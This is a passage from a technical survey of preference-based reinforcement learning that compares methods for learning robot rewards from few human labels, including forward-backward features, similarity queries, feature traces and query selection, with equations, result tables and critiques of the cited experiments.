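(Each of these three columns gives the better of two scores, one from an agent trained on the average sampled reward and one from an agent trained on the most probable reward. The main text and the appendix swap the labels of these two scores, so taking the better one avoids the question of which is which.)

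With both kinds of training, the agents beat the best recording on all five games. In the main text, Brown and colleagues report that combining the losses worked better than using either alone. The appendix supports this for self-supervised training, which did worse than the combination on every game. The benefit of adding the self-supervised tasks to the preference loss is less clear. They helped a great deal on Beam Rider and somewhat on Seaquest, made almost no difference on Enduro and Breakout, and lowered the score by a quarter on Space Invaders. The published spreads measure variation across 30 games played by a finished agent, not across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

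The results for self-supervised training alone are the most relevant to the fourth view, because in that case the labels set only the 64 weights. The agent did well on Breakout and Seaquest, much worse than the best recording on Beam Rider, and scored zero on Enduro. Points in Enduro come from overtaking cars, and an overtaken car takes up few pixels for a short time. Perhaps a network can do well on all four training tasks without encoding the car clearly.

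Sampling can't reveal this kind of failure, because all 100,000 sampled rewards use the same 64 features and miss anything important those features leave out. Brown and colleagues list detecting a missing feature as an open problem. They suggest adding exploratory behaviour to the data, since theirs came from just 12 recordings.

### Features that describe where a policy leads

Bayesian REX also learns a policy only after the reward is known, and its agents trained on 50 million frames per game. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced features that come with a family of policies, so that specifying a reward also selects a policy.

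Their starting point is the successor measure, which records how much time a policy $\pi$ will spend in each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting less:

$$M^\pi(s, a, s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a,\; \pi)$$

Suppose a robot walks from A to B to C and stays there, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Starting from A, the successor measure is 1 for A, 0.5 for B, and 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 0.5 for C. If the reward is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, the policy's value is 0.5. If the reward is −1 at B and 3 at C, its value is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. The same three numbers give the policy's value under any reward.

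A robot has far too many states for such a table, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two networks:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s')\, \rho(s')$$

The forward features $F$ describe where a policy leads from here, and the backward features $B$ describe each possible destination. Both are lists of $d$ numbers. The factor $\rho(s')$ is how common $s'$ is in the data, and the task vector $z$ selects one policy, $\pi_z$, from the family. Multiplying by a reward and adding up gives the policy's value:

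$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s')\, r(s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[B(s')\, r(s')\big]$$

Let $\pi_z$ take the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ in each state. When $z = z_r$, the policy chooses the action with the highest value under its own value function, which makes it optimal. If the approximation were exact, averaging the product of $B$ and the reward would give the best policy for any reward, with no further training.

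The networks train on recorded behaviour without rewards, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^\dagger) - \gamma \bar F(s',a',z)^\top \bar B(s^\dagger)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ takes there, $s^\dagger$ is a random state from the data, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The first term makes the expected visits to $s^\dagger$ consistent from one step to the next. The second raises the estimate for the state the agent has just reached, because otherwise the networks could minimise the loss by predicting no visits anywhere. Another loss keeps the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ close to the identity matrix, so the features can't all collapse into one.

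### Finding the task vector from preferences

The formula for $z_r$ needs rewards, which PbRL doesn't have. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues show how to find the task vector from preference labels directly. Their method, FB-PbRL, works offline, and its derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the reward is linear in the backward features, $r(s) = B(s)^\top \psi$.
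2. The task vector is then $z = \mathbb{E}[B(s) B(s)^\top]\, \psi$. If the average in front of $\psi$ is exactly the identity matrix, $z = \psi$, so the vector that defines the reward also selects the policy.
3. Let $z_\sigma$ be the average of $B$ over the $k$ steps of segment $\sigma$. The segment's total reward is $k\, z^\top z_\sigma$.
4. Put these totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, divided by $k$ so that the length of the clips drops out.

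For a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected one $\sigma^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + e^{-z \cdot (z_{\sigma^+} - z_{\sigma^-})}\Big)$$

The preference loss has the form of a contrastive loss, like the one in SimCLR, a method for learning image features. Minimizing it moves $z$ towards the features of preferred clips and away from those of rejected ones. Suppose $z$ is (1, 0), and the features average (0.8, 0.3) over the preferred clip and (0.2, 0.5) over the rejected one. The predicted probability of the observed preference is then 0.65, and the update moves $z$ in the direction (0.6, −0.2).

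With $B$ frozen, $z$ is the only unknown, and it has just 50 or 100 numbers. The search amounts to logistic regression, as in the hopping robot example. The loss is convex in $z$, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. (In practice Yang and colleagues use cosine similarity and hold $z$ at a fixed length. They argue that the problem stays convex, but vectors of fixed length form a sphere, which isn't a convex set, so the guarantee strictly covers only the version without this constraint.)

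In an optional fine-tuning stage, FB-PbRL also uses the preference loss to change $B$, while $F$ and the policy train further around the current task vector instead of random ones. Yang and colleagues plotted the features of recorded Walker-walk clips before and after fine-tuning. With frozen features, the task vector lay away from the clips. After fine-tuning, it lay among them, and clips with similar true returns were closer together. These distances are only suggestive, because the plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and mainly preserves close neighbours.

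### Results with 2,000 pairs

For each kind of robot, Yang and colleagues used 5 million recorded steps of an agent that sought unfamiliar states without being given a task. They pretrained one model per robot and used it for four tasks. For each task, a scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips. The table gives average returns over the four tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Robot | Best rival, labels | Frozen features, labels | Frozen features, true rewards | Fine-tuned features, labels |
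|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313.4 | 423.7 | 385.6 | 621.7 |
| Walker | 253.8 | 533.4 | 719.9 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 631.1 | 663.4 | 561.7 | 846.9 |
| Pointmass | 337.5 | 69.1 | 398.5 | 570.8 |

(The published average for frozen features on the cheetah is 344.7, but the four tasks listed above it average 423.7. With the correct figure, fine-tuning adds 198 points instead of 277.)

FB-PbRL with fine-tuning did best in all four environments. Even the frozen version beat every rival method in three of them, though only slightly on the quadruped. It did not beat them all in Pointmass, where a dot moves through a maze to a goal.

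Better reward features probably explain only part of this lead. The five rivals learn from preferences in quite different ways, yet all scored between 232 and 254 on the walker, so perhaps they failed mainly at learning a policy from aimless recordings. Yang and colleagues didn't test this by running the rivals' policy learning on the true reward. They did fit an ordinary reward network to the 2,000 labels and use it to guide the fine-tuning. This version scored 600.6 on the walker, well below the full method's 762.9 but more than twice the best rival's score, so much of the gain seems to come from the pretrained policies.

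The method also requires more computation. Training on all four walker tasks took 68.5 hours, including pretraining, compared with 44 hours for OPRL, the best competing method on that robot.

If only a few parameters are fitted to the labels, a few hundred labels should be nearly enough. In a test on the quadruped with shorter clips, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the fine-tuned version's return by only about 10%. In a separate test, it kept its lead when a program corrupted a fifth of the labels. On the walker, with fewer than 500 pairs, it fell less than 10% short of the best competing method that uses true rewards.

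The results with human labels are more mixed. In the Pen tasks, a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position, and people compared 100 pairs of clips.

| Task | Human labels | Best rival | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, recordings of people | 100 | 76.3 | 70.2 |
| Pen, recordings of a trained imitator | 100 | 75.1 | 89.0 |
| Pressing a button from above | 200 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

Only the second difference is larger than the spread between runs. It is also unclear how much the labels contributed to the Pen scores. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human labels in the first task and 55% in the second contradicted the true reward, which is worse than random labeling. They had also changed the network and added a loss that makes the policy copy recorded actions, because the standard version performed badly. High scores despite such labels suggest that much of the performance came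 from copying. A run without any labels would show how much.

### Why frozen features fall short

Fine-tuning raised the average return by 184 to 502 points. The gap might exist because the labels select the wrong task vector, or because the pretrained features and policies do not contain a good solution.

The column with true rewards helps to separate the effect of poor features from that of a poor task vector, since it uses frozen features but computes the task vector $z_r$ from the rewards of 10,000 steps. On the walker, this raised the return from 533.4 to 719.9, close to the fine-tuned score, so the frozen features were mostly good enough and the labels had led to a poor task vector. On the cheetah and the quadruped, true rewards did no better than labels, so the problem there seems to lie in what the model learned before it had a task.

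This diagnosis is tentative, partly because the true rewards and the labels came from different samples of the data. Results for such features also vary widely between implementations. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) reports returns of only 400 on the walker and 246 on the quadruped for forward-backward features with true rewards.

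Other work also finds that a model can contain a good policy without selecting it. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes recent evidence that the selected task vector can be far from the best available, even when rewards are known. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) searches for a better vector over a few episodes in the environment, which an offline method like FB-PbRL can't do.

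The features themselves are also likely to have gaps. As Touati and Ollivier point out, a vector of $d$ numbers can't represent every reward, and any reward uncorrelated with $B$ counts as zero. Suppose the hopping robot has two backward features, one for speed (1 if fast, −1 if slow) and one for height (1 if tall, −1 if crouched), and all four combinations are equally common. The teacher wants it to stand tall when fast and crouch when slow, so the reward is 1 when the two features match and −1 when they don't.

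| Speed | Height | Reward | $B$ times reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | (−1, −1) |

The last column averages to (0, 0), so the task vector contains no information about what the teacher wants, even though the features record both speed and height. More labels wouldn't help unless a third feature recorded whether speed and height match.

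Features with few dimensions tend to capture broad, long-range patterns first and blur local detail. In a small maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. With fewer, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. A robot with continuous movement has infinitely many combinations, but FB-PbRL uses 50 or 100 dimensions. That may still be enough for the rewards people care about, since the theorem covers all possible rewards.

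Training can also fail to find the best features that fit. The features depend on the policies, which depend on the features, so the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply. Zheng and colleagues found that even in a world with three states, the errors were still clearly above zero after 100,000 updates. They propose learning the features for a fixed policy, the one that produced the data, and improving on it once when a reward arrives. This converged in the three-state world. With true rewards, it raised the return on the quadruped from 246 to 645 but made little difference on the walker.

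Yang and colleagues checked whether their features can express the true rewards by fitting a weighted sum of the frozen features to the rewards of 10,000 steps. The mean squared errors ranged from 0.0004 to 0.058, which they take as strong support for the linear assumption. But an error of 0.058 means that a typical prediction is off by 0.24, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The smallest errors are also weak evidence, because they come from Pointmass, where nearly every step has a reward of zero. If one step in 1,000 had a reward of 1, always predicting zero would give an error of only 0.001.

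The smallest error, 0.0004, was for the goal in the bottom right of the maze, where FB-PbRL failed almost completely. Its return was 6.2 even with fine-tuning, compared with 598 to 927 for the other three goals. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recordings, which start in the top left and rarely reach the bottom right. Frozen features with true rewards reached 236 on this goal, though results varied widely between runs, so the recordings weren't entirely useless. The labels were probably a problem too, since comparing two clips gives little information about a goal that neither comes near.

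Fine-tuning also gives the policy another million training steps on a single task, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of better reward features. Yang and colleagues did find that fine-tuning worked less well without the preference loss on two walking tasks, but their two descriptions of the algorithm differ on whether switching off that loss also stops the search for the task vector. A clearer test would keep $B$ frozen and train only $F$, the policy, and the task vector.

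Still, the results for FB-PbRL and Bayesian REX both suggest that features learned without any labels are sometimes good enough, but that letting the labels influence the features usually helps. Nobody can tell in advance when label-free features will be good enough. Touati and Ollivier suggest another remedy: training $B$ only on the aspects of the state that matter, if someone knows what they are. The SIRL method collects that knowledge by asking people which behaviours are alike.

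## Asking people which behaviours are similar

A recording of a robot arm carrying a mug contains the mug's height, its distance from a laptop and the angle of every joint, but it doesn't show which few quantities the owner cares about. On the fifth view, more data of this kind can't supply that information, so some human effort should go into teaching the representation itself. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that people are the final judges of what a robot does, so matching its representation to theirs should be an explicit goal, alongside learning the task.

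*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues for learning features that can be reused across rewards, using the example of a robot that brings its owner coffee. The robot should carry the mug close to the table when it is the owner's favourite, in case it slips, but well above the table when steam from a meal confuses its sensors, to avoid a collision. The owner may want a full mug kept away from the laptop, but a mug with only an espresso in it kept close to the laptop, so the rest of the table stays clear. The reward changes each time, sometimes for reasons the robot can't observe, but the features behind it, height above the table and distance from the laptop, stay the same. A robot that has already learned these features only needs to learn a new way of combining them.

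Preference labels are a poor way to teach these features, because each label reflects one day's reward. If the owner cares only about the table today, a hundred comparisons don't train the reward model to represent the laptop. The reward model may also rely on a feature that only correlates with the labels, like colour in the toy-box example. Asking people to list the features isn't reliable either, since they can't always break down what they care about into separate concepts, but they can often tell when two behaviours are alike.

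### The query and the loss

In a similarity query, a person watches three clips and picks the two that are most alike. Bobu and colleagues use three clips rather than asking whether two are similar, because people are better at relative judgements than at applying a fixed threshold. They assume that people find two behaviours similar when all the features that matter are similar, even if the motions are very different, and find them different when any of those features differs.

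SIRL trains a network $\phi$ that turns a whole clip into an embedding. In the robot-arm experiments, a clip has 21 states of 97 numbers each, so $\phi$ compresses 2,037 numbers into 6. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two embeddings. The triplet loss compares an anchor clip $A$ with a similar clip $P$ and a dissimilar clip $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}}(A, P, N) = \max\big(0,\; d(A, P) - d(A, N) + \alpha\big)$$

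It reaches zero once the anchor is closer to $P$ than to $N$ by a margin $\alpha$. A person who picks two clips out of three hasn't named an anchor, so SIRL applies the loss in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}}(P_1, P_2, N) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{trip}}(P_2, P_1, N)$$

Suppose the embedding has two numbers and $\alpha$ is 1. In clip 1 the arm swings left, and in clip 2 it swings right, but in both it carries the mug low and far from the laptop. In clip 3 it swings left and carries the mug high. An untrained network might mostly respond to the direction of the swing and place clips 1, 2 and 3 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1).

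The person picks clips 1 and 2 as the most similar pair. With clip 1 as the anchor, the squared distances are 4 to clip 2 and 1 to clip 3, so the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. With clip 2 as the anchor, the squared distances are 4 to clip 1 and 5 to clip 3, so the loss is 0. A one-way loss anchored on clip 2 would therefore not update the network, even though clip 1 is still closer to clip 3 than to clip 2. Training with both anchors pulls clips 1 and 2 together and pushes clip 3 away. Both terms are zero once the embeddings are, for example, (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2).

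In SIRL, a person decides which behaviours are similar. Self-supervised contrastive methods use losses like SIRL's, but they generate similar pairs automatically, for instance by pairing an image with a cropped copy of it.

SIRL then freezes $\phi$ and uses preference labels to train a reward network $R$ on its embeddings. $R$ gives each whole clip $\xi$ a single score, $R(\phi(\xi))$, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the scores of two clips. On the robot arm, $R$ has two layers of 1,024 units, so the labels still train a large network, though it has only six inputs.

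SIRL worked better when its embedding was frozen than when it was fine-tuned on the preference labels, whereas every other method that Bobu and colleagues tried did better with fine-tuning. FB-PbRL also gained a lot from fine-tuning. Perhaps fine-tuning on a few preference labels can improve features less, and damage them more, when those features already come from human judgements.

### A study with ten people

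With simulated people, SIRL beat self-supervised features once it had enough queries. Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 from their campus and told them about two features, the arm's height above the table and its distance from the laptop.

Each participant answered 100 similarity queries. They then received a scenario that implied a preference, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should avoid by staying high above the table, and answered 100 preference queries with that scenario in mind. Bobu and colleagues trained one shared embedding on all 1,000 similarity answers. They trained a separate reward network for each person on 70 of that person's preference answers and tested it on the other 30.

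They tested whether the embedding contained the two features by fitting a linear regression to predict the features from it. The error was about half that for an embedding with random weights. The reward networks also predicted preferences more accurately with SIRL than with the random embedding (p = 0.025), though the gain was much smaller than in simulation. The gain was almost the same when the embedding came from the other nine people's similarity answers (p = 0.043), so a new user could benefit without answering similarity queries.

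These results are encouraging, but the random embedding is a weak baseline. Bobu and colleagues chose it because it had been the best realistic alternative in simulation, so the study doesn't show that SIRL beats self-supervised features when real people answer the queries. It also doesn't show whether having participants answer 100 more preference queries instead would have worked better. The study measured how well the rewards predicted choices, but didn't use them to control a robot.

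The participants mostly had technical backgrounds, and they knew which two features mattered before they saw any clips. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost engineered the representation they then recovered. The study is therefore better evidence that similarity answers can convey known features than that they can uncover unknown ones. Some participants also found that their judgement changed with the angle they viewed the arm from.

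### When similarity depends on the preference

Some participants struggled to weigh one feature against the other. Suppose the robot carries the mug low and far from the laptop in clip X, low and near it in clip Y, and high and far from it in clip Z. X matches Y in height but matches Z in distance. A person worried about breaking the mug might pair X with Y, while a person worried about spills might pair X with Z.

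This is a problem for the argument behind SIRL, which relies on similarity judgements not depending on what the person wants today. In this example, the answer depends on how much each feature matters, which preference queries are supposed to find out. Pooling answers from people with different priorities would also give the network contradictory targets. The problem shouldn't arise when two clips match in every relevant feature and the third differs, but a program can't pick out such triplets until it has learned the features. Bobu and colleagues suggest using the current estimate of the features to choose queries, so that the queries improve as the embedding does.

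*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) simplifies the person's judgement in each preference query by having the robot direct their attention to particular features. The method weights each feature by how much the person attended to it, and a weight of zero removes the feature from the Bradley-Terry probability. However, the robot must already have a list of features.

### Teaching one feature at a time

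A person who teaches each feature separately doesn't have to make such trade-offs. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced FERL, a method that begins when someone pushes a robot off its path. If the robot's existing features can't explain the push, the person teaches a new one by providing feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person places the gripper above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe.

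Each state in a trace should have a higher feature value than every later state. FERL trains a small network on pairs of states from the same trace with the Bradley-Terry formula, using feature values in place of rewards. The feature should be near 1 at the start of every trace and near 0 at the end, so the method also treats any two starting states, or any two end states, as tied. Traces on the real arm averaged 39 states. Ten traces of that length give 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties, although neighbouring states are so alike that many of the pairs add little information. Once the robot has learned the new feature, it uses the original push to work out how much weight to give it.

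Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, taught three features to a simulated arm with ten traces each. The errors in their features were much closer to an expert teacher's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, though an expert supplied the pushes that determined the weights.

These participants, too, taught features that someone had described to them. A person must also be able to show the feature by moving the arm, which would be hard for something like comfort. The traces also didn't give the network all the knowledge it needed. Positions and orientations were correlated in the data, which made learning harder, so Bobu and colleagues trained each feature on only one of the two. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that building structure into a robot's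 representation helps only if the structure is correct.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that people can teach every feature before the robot learns any reward. Two 2026 methods replace the traces with other kinds of input. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out that moving a robot changes many features at once and doesn't let a person express a preference about how objects relate to each other. They have the person rearrange the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the moved object can explain the edit.

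*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken-style corrections instead. If a user tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature, generalises it to other electronics, and removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. Demonstrations then determine the features' weights. In a study, 12 participants rated this method significantly higher on task performance than one that could only add features. However, the language model relies on common sense, which works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones, where a robot most needs its owner's input.

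### Aligning a visual encoder

SIRL and FERL receive the positions of the relevant objects as numbers. A robot that has only camera images must first learn to extract such information. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, start from an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs and use human feedback to retrain its last layer, which turns each frame into 32 numbers. Their method, RAPL, has four steps:

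1. A person ranks three videos from best to worst, $i$, $j$ and $k$.
2. RAPL interprets this as a similarity judgement, in which the best video is more like the second than the third.
3. The last layer trains to make such judgements likely, using the probability
$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}$$
where $d$ is the optimal-transport distance between the frames of two videos, the lowest total cost of matching them.
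4. The robot earns a reward for each frame according to how well it matches a demonstration of the preferred behaviour.

RAPL uses all the preference feedback to train the representation, and there is no separate reward network to train. But it derives similarity from preference, which SIRL is designed to avoid. If the owner ranks videos when only the table matters, the rankings don't train the network to represent distance from the laptop. A new preference may then require new rankings, whereas SIRL's embedding is meant to serve many preferences.

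In simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal at the same time. With RAPL's reward, learned from 150 rankings by a simulated person, the arm succeeded in about 70% of attempts, roughly as often as with the true reward. With 25 rankings, it still succeeded in about 45%. When the same kind of reward was built on image networks without preference feedback, the success rate rarely exceeded 10%, which is good evidence that the feedback improved the representation. A conventional reward network trained on the same 150 rankings did no better than 10%, but it didn't have the ten expert demonstrations that RAPL used for its reward.

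Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, then tested RAPL on a real robot arm with human rankings. They report that collecting 200 rankings for one task takes about a day. They instead used RAPL to generate 200 artificial rankings from 20 human ones, and with the artificial rankings they fine-tuned a policy that already did the task, but in ways the user disliked. The table shows how often the user approved of the result over 15 setups.

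| Task | Before fine-tuning | 100 human rankings, used directly | RAPL, 20 rankings | Reward network, 20 rankings | Reward network, 60 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lift a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

RAPL's average of 0.67 equals the average with 100 human rankings, which is why Tian and colleagues describe a fivefold saving. A reward network trained on the same 20 rankings didn't improve the average. With 15 setups per task, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the order of the leading methods is uncertain. The saving may also be smaller than fivefold, because RAPL trains on rankings of three videos, each containing three pairwise comparisons, while the algorithm that fine-tunes the policy needs only pairs.

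### Whether the effort pays for itself

Similarity queries are meant to save human effort, but answering them also takes effort, and SIRL can need hundreds. With 100 simulated queries on the robot arm, its frozen embedding was no more useful than a random one. Someone who wants to teach one robot a single preference might do better to answer preference queries from the start.

Bobu and colleagues reply that many people can share the work, because the queries aren't about any particular task, and that the resulting embedding can serve many rewards. Suppose 1,000 similarity answers produce an embedding that saves 50 preference labels each time someone teaches a new preference. The effort pays for itself after 20 preferences, whether they come from 20 people or from one person in 20 situations. (The figure of 50 is only an illustration, since the user study measured accuracy with a fixed number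 of labels.)

Sharing answers between people works only if they care about roughly the same features. The left-out participants in the SIRL study benefited from other people's answers, but everyone was given the same two features. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) found more variety when people could choose their own features. Its method learns how context changes the importance of a feature, for example that distance from a stove stops mattering when the stove is off. People see two states and say in which one the robot better respects a named feature.

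Twelve people used it to teach a simulated arm how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person. Six had much the same preference, but the other six described five different variations. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five had variants of their own. So a shared representation could be a starting point, but many users would probably still have to adjust it. The participants' ratings of what the robot had learned levelled off between 50 and 100 queries per feature.

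*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also learns shared features $\phi$, but from many people's ordinary preference rankings, so nobody has to answer a separate kind of query. Each person $h$ has their own weights $w_h$, and their reward is $\phi \cdot w_h$. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains a shared encoder on all users' recorded behaviour without using their labels, then freezes the encoder and fits a reward for each group of similar users.

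In simulation, Bobu and colleagues found that a version of pooled preferences produced worse features than SIRL when both used the same total number of answers. In a small grid world, spreading the answers over 50 simulated people worked worse than spreading them over ten, because each person's reward then had too few labels. This supports using similarity queries when answers are scarce, but it is less informative for a company that already has preference labels from thousands of users.

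Another way to reduce the effort is to collect similarity data from something people already want to do. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, had 25 people customise the videos, sounds and head movements that a small home robot uses to signal what it is doing. The participants scrolled through up to 100 options at a time and tried out those that looked interesting. The method, CLEA, treats the options a person tried as similar to each other, and likewise the options they ignored, then trains with SIRL's two-way triplet loss. Each person tried about 73 options and spent an average of 9 seconds on each, compared with 27 seconds per choice in a separate interface where they picked a favourite out of three.

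This signal is noisy because someone may try two options that have nothing in common, but the features still helped predict the rankings of 42 new people. This is better evidence than the SIRL study's that features can be shared between people, because nobody had told these people what to prefer. The method may work less well once users know a robot and have stopped exploring.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training could complement similarity queries by removing many irrelevant features without human input, before human answers refine the rest. The CLEA results fit this suggestion. Dennler and colleagues measured how quickly a linear reward model learned each person's preferences, using three types of signal and five embedding sizes. In 12 of these 15 tests, the best features came from training on both CLEA's loss and a loss for reconstructing the input. Reconstruction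 alone was best in two tests and CLEA alone in one.

But the combination doesn't always help. Gestures of fear and excitement can have nearly the same joint angles, so reconstruction pulls their features together while CLEA pushes them apart. In SIRL's simulations, pretraining on reconstruction helped in the grid world but made the features worse on the robot arm, where the input was much larger and its parts were correlated.

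## How many labels are saved, and what saves them

Researchers holding each of the five views report savings in preference labels, but their methods differ a lot in what else they need. Some use millions of recorded steps, some require people to answer another kind of question, and most need someone to adjust their settings. Other researchers have found savings of similar size from better questions, exploration or optimisation, without trying to improve the reward model's features.

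### Costs that a label count omits

Environment steps are easy to collect in simulation but hard to collect on a real robot. An online agent typically takes about 500,000 steps to learn one walker task. FB-PbRL, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, needs no more steps once it has its data, but someone must first record 5 million steps for each robot. At 500,000 steps per task, FB-PbRL uses fewer steps overall only if the robot has more than ten tasks to learn.

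The table shows how many labels one or two methods from each view used in their main experiments. The counts come from different tasks and scores, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| View | Method | Preference labels | Other human answers | Unlabelled experience | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore first | PEBBLE | 1,400 (locomotion) | None | 10,000 steps before the first question | Little |
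| Augment and infer | SURF | 100 or 1,000 (locomotion) | None | As for PEBBLE | Scoring four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one |
| Augment and infer | VOTP | 10 | None | A recorded dataset | A pretrained video network |
| Predict what happens next | REED | 50 to 1,000 (locomotion) | None | 9,000 steps before the first question | 20 passes over the buffer before each round |
| Learn features first | FB-PbRL | 2,000 per task | None | 5 million recorded steps per robot | 68.5 hours for four walker tasks |
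| Ask about similarity | SIRL | 100 per person | 1,000, shared by ten people | Clips of a robot arm | Training one embedding |

The table leaves out the labels needed for tuning because hardly anyone counts them. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned every setting of every algorithm separately for each environment, which they could do because they knew the true reward. A robot's owner doesn't know it. The owner would also need mostly new labels for each setting, because changing the settings changes the behaviour that people have to judge. Trying three settings at 2,500 labels each could take 7,500 labels, and the owner would still have to work out which agent was best.

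Settings can matter more than the choice of method. UBP2 plans its actions with a learned model of the environment, and Nabail and colleagues chose how many steps ahead it should plan for each task. On Sweep Into, its success rate averaged over training was 36.4% with seven steps and 15.0% with eleven. That difference is larger than UBP2's average lead over any method it was compared with.

### Saving labels through exploration

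RUNE, introduced in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps PEBBLE's reward network and changes only what the agent tries. It pays the agent the average score of PEBBLE's three reward models plus a bonus for their disagreement:

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ is the standard deviation of the three scores, and the weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training. If the models score one step at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the agent initially gets a reward of about 0.304. If they score another at −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, it gets about 0.220. The bonus is small and mostly affects how steps with similar average scores rank.

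On six Meta-World tasks with 500 to 5,000 labels, RUNE reached an average success rate of 95%, compared with 82% for PEBBLE. Even with twice as many labels, PEBBLE reached only 90%. But the drop from halving PEBBLE's labels was small, so it was not very short of labels. RUNE's results also use the best of three decay rates, while PEBBLE's use its original settings. Several scores are 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four successful runs and one failed run would give.

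The same experiments included two exploration bonuses based on predicting the next state. One rewards the agent when a prediction is wrong, and the other when five prediction models disagree. Both made PEBBLE learn faster, so a model that predicts the next state can help even when the reward model never uses its features. RUNE and PEBBLE use the same network, but RUNE's learned rewards were closer to the true reward on behaviour from random policies, so better data alone can improve a learned reward.

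RUNE's gains were smaller in later tests. It averaged 60% over six Meta-World tasks in the *SENIOR* experiments, against 53% for PEBBLE, and the two had the same mean in the REED experiments.

### Saving labels through better questions

To choose questions, *SENIOR* first keeps the 30% of candidate pairs of clips in which the robot's gripper moves around most. From these, it picks the pairs in which the gripper's direction of movement differs most between the two clips. It finds the directions by principal component analysis, which identifies a line but not which way the gripper travels along it, so it could sometimes mistake similar movements for opposite ones. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its own recent experience.

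SENIOR can be added to PEBBLE or to Meta-Reward-Net, which trains the reward model partly through the critic. Meta-Reward-Net's inner loop trains the critic and policy on the current reward. Its outer loop then adjusts the reward model so that the critic's values agree better with the preference labels. This can correct a reward that fits the labels but leads the critic to assign high values to the wrong behaviour.

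With 250 labels on four Meta-World tasks and 1,000 on two others, SENIOR raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86%, and Meta-Reward-Net's from 54% to 97%. On Door Lock, SENIOR combined with Meta-Reward-Net succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Choosing better questions and adding the exploration bonus each helped on its own. Better questions accounted for most of the improvement on Door Lock, and the exploration bonus did well on Handle Press.

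The experiments also covered four tasks on a real robot arm. The policies were trained in simulation and then run on the arm 20 times per task, without further training.

| Task | PEBBLE | Meta-Reward-Net | RUNE with Meta-Reward-Net | SENIOR with Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 50% | 55% | 40% | 85% |
| Close a door | 45% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Open a box | 30% | 35% | 55% | 90% |
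| Close a box | 10% | 30% | 35% | 60% |

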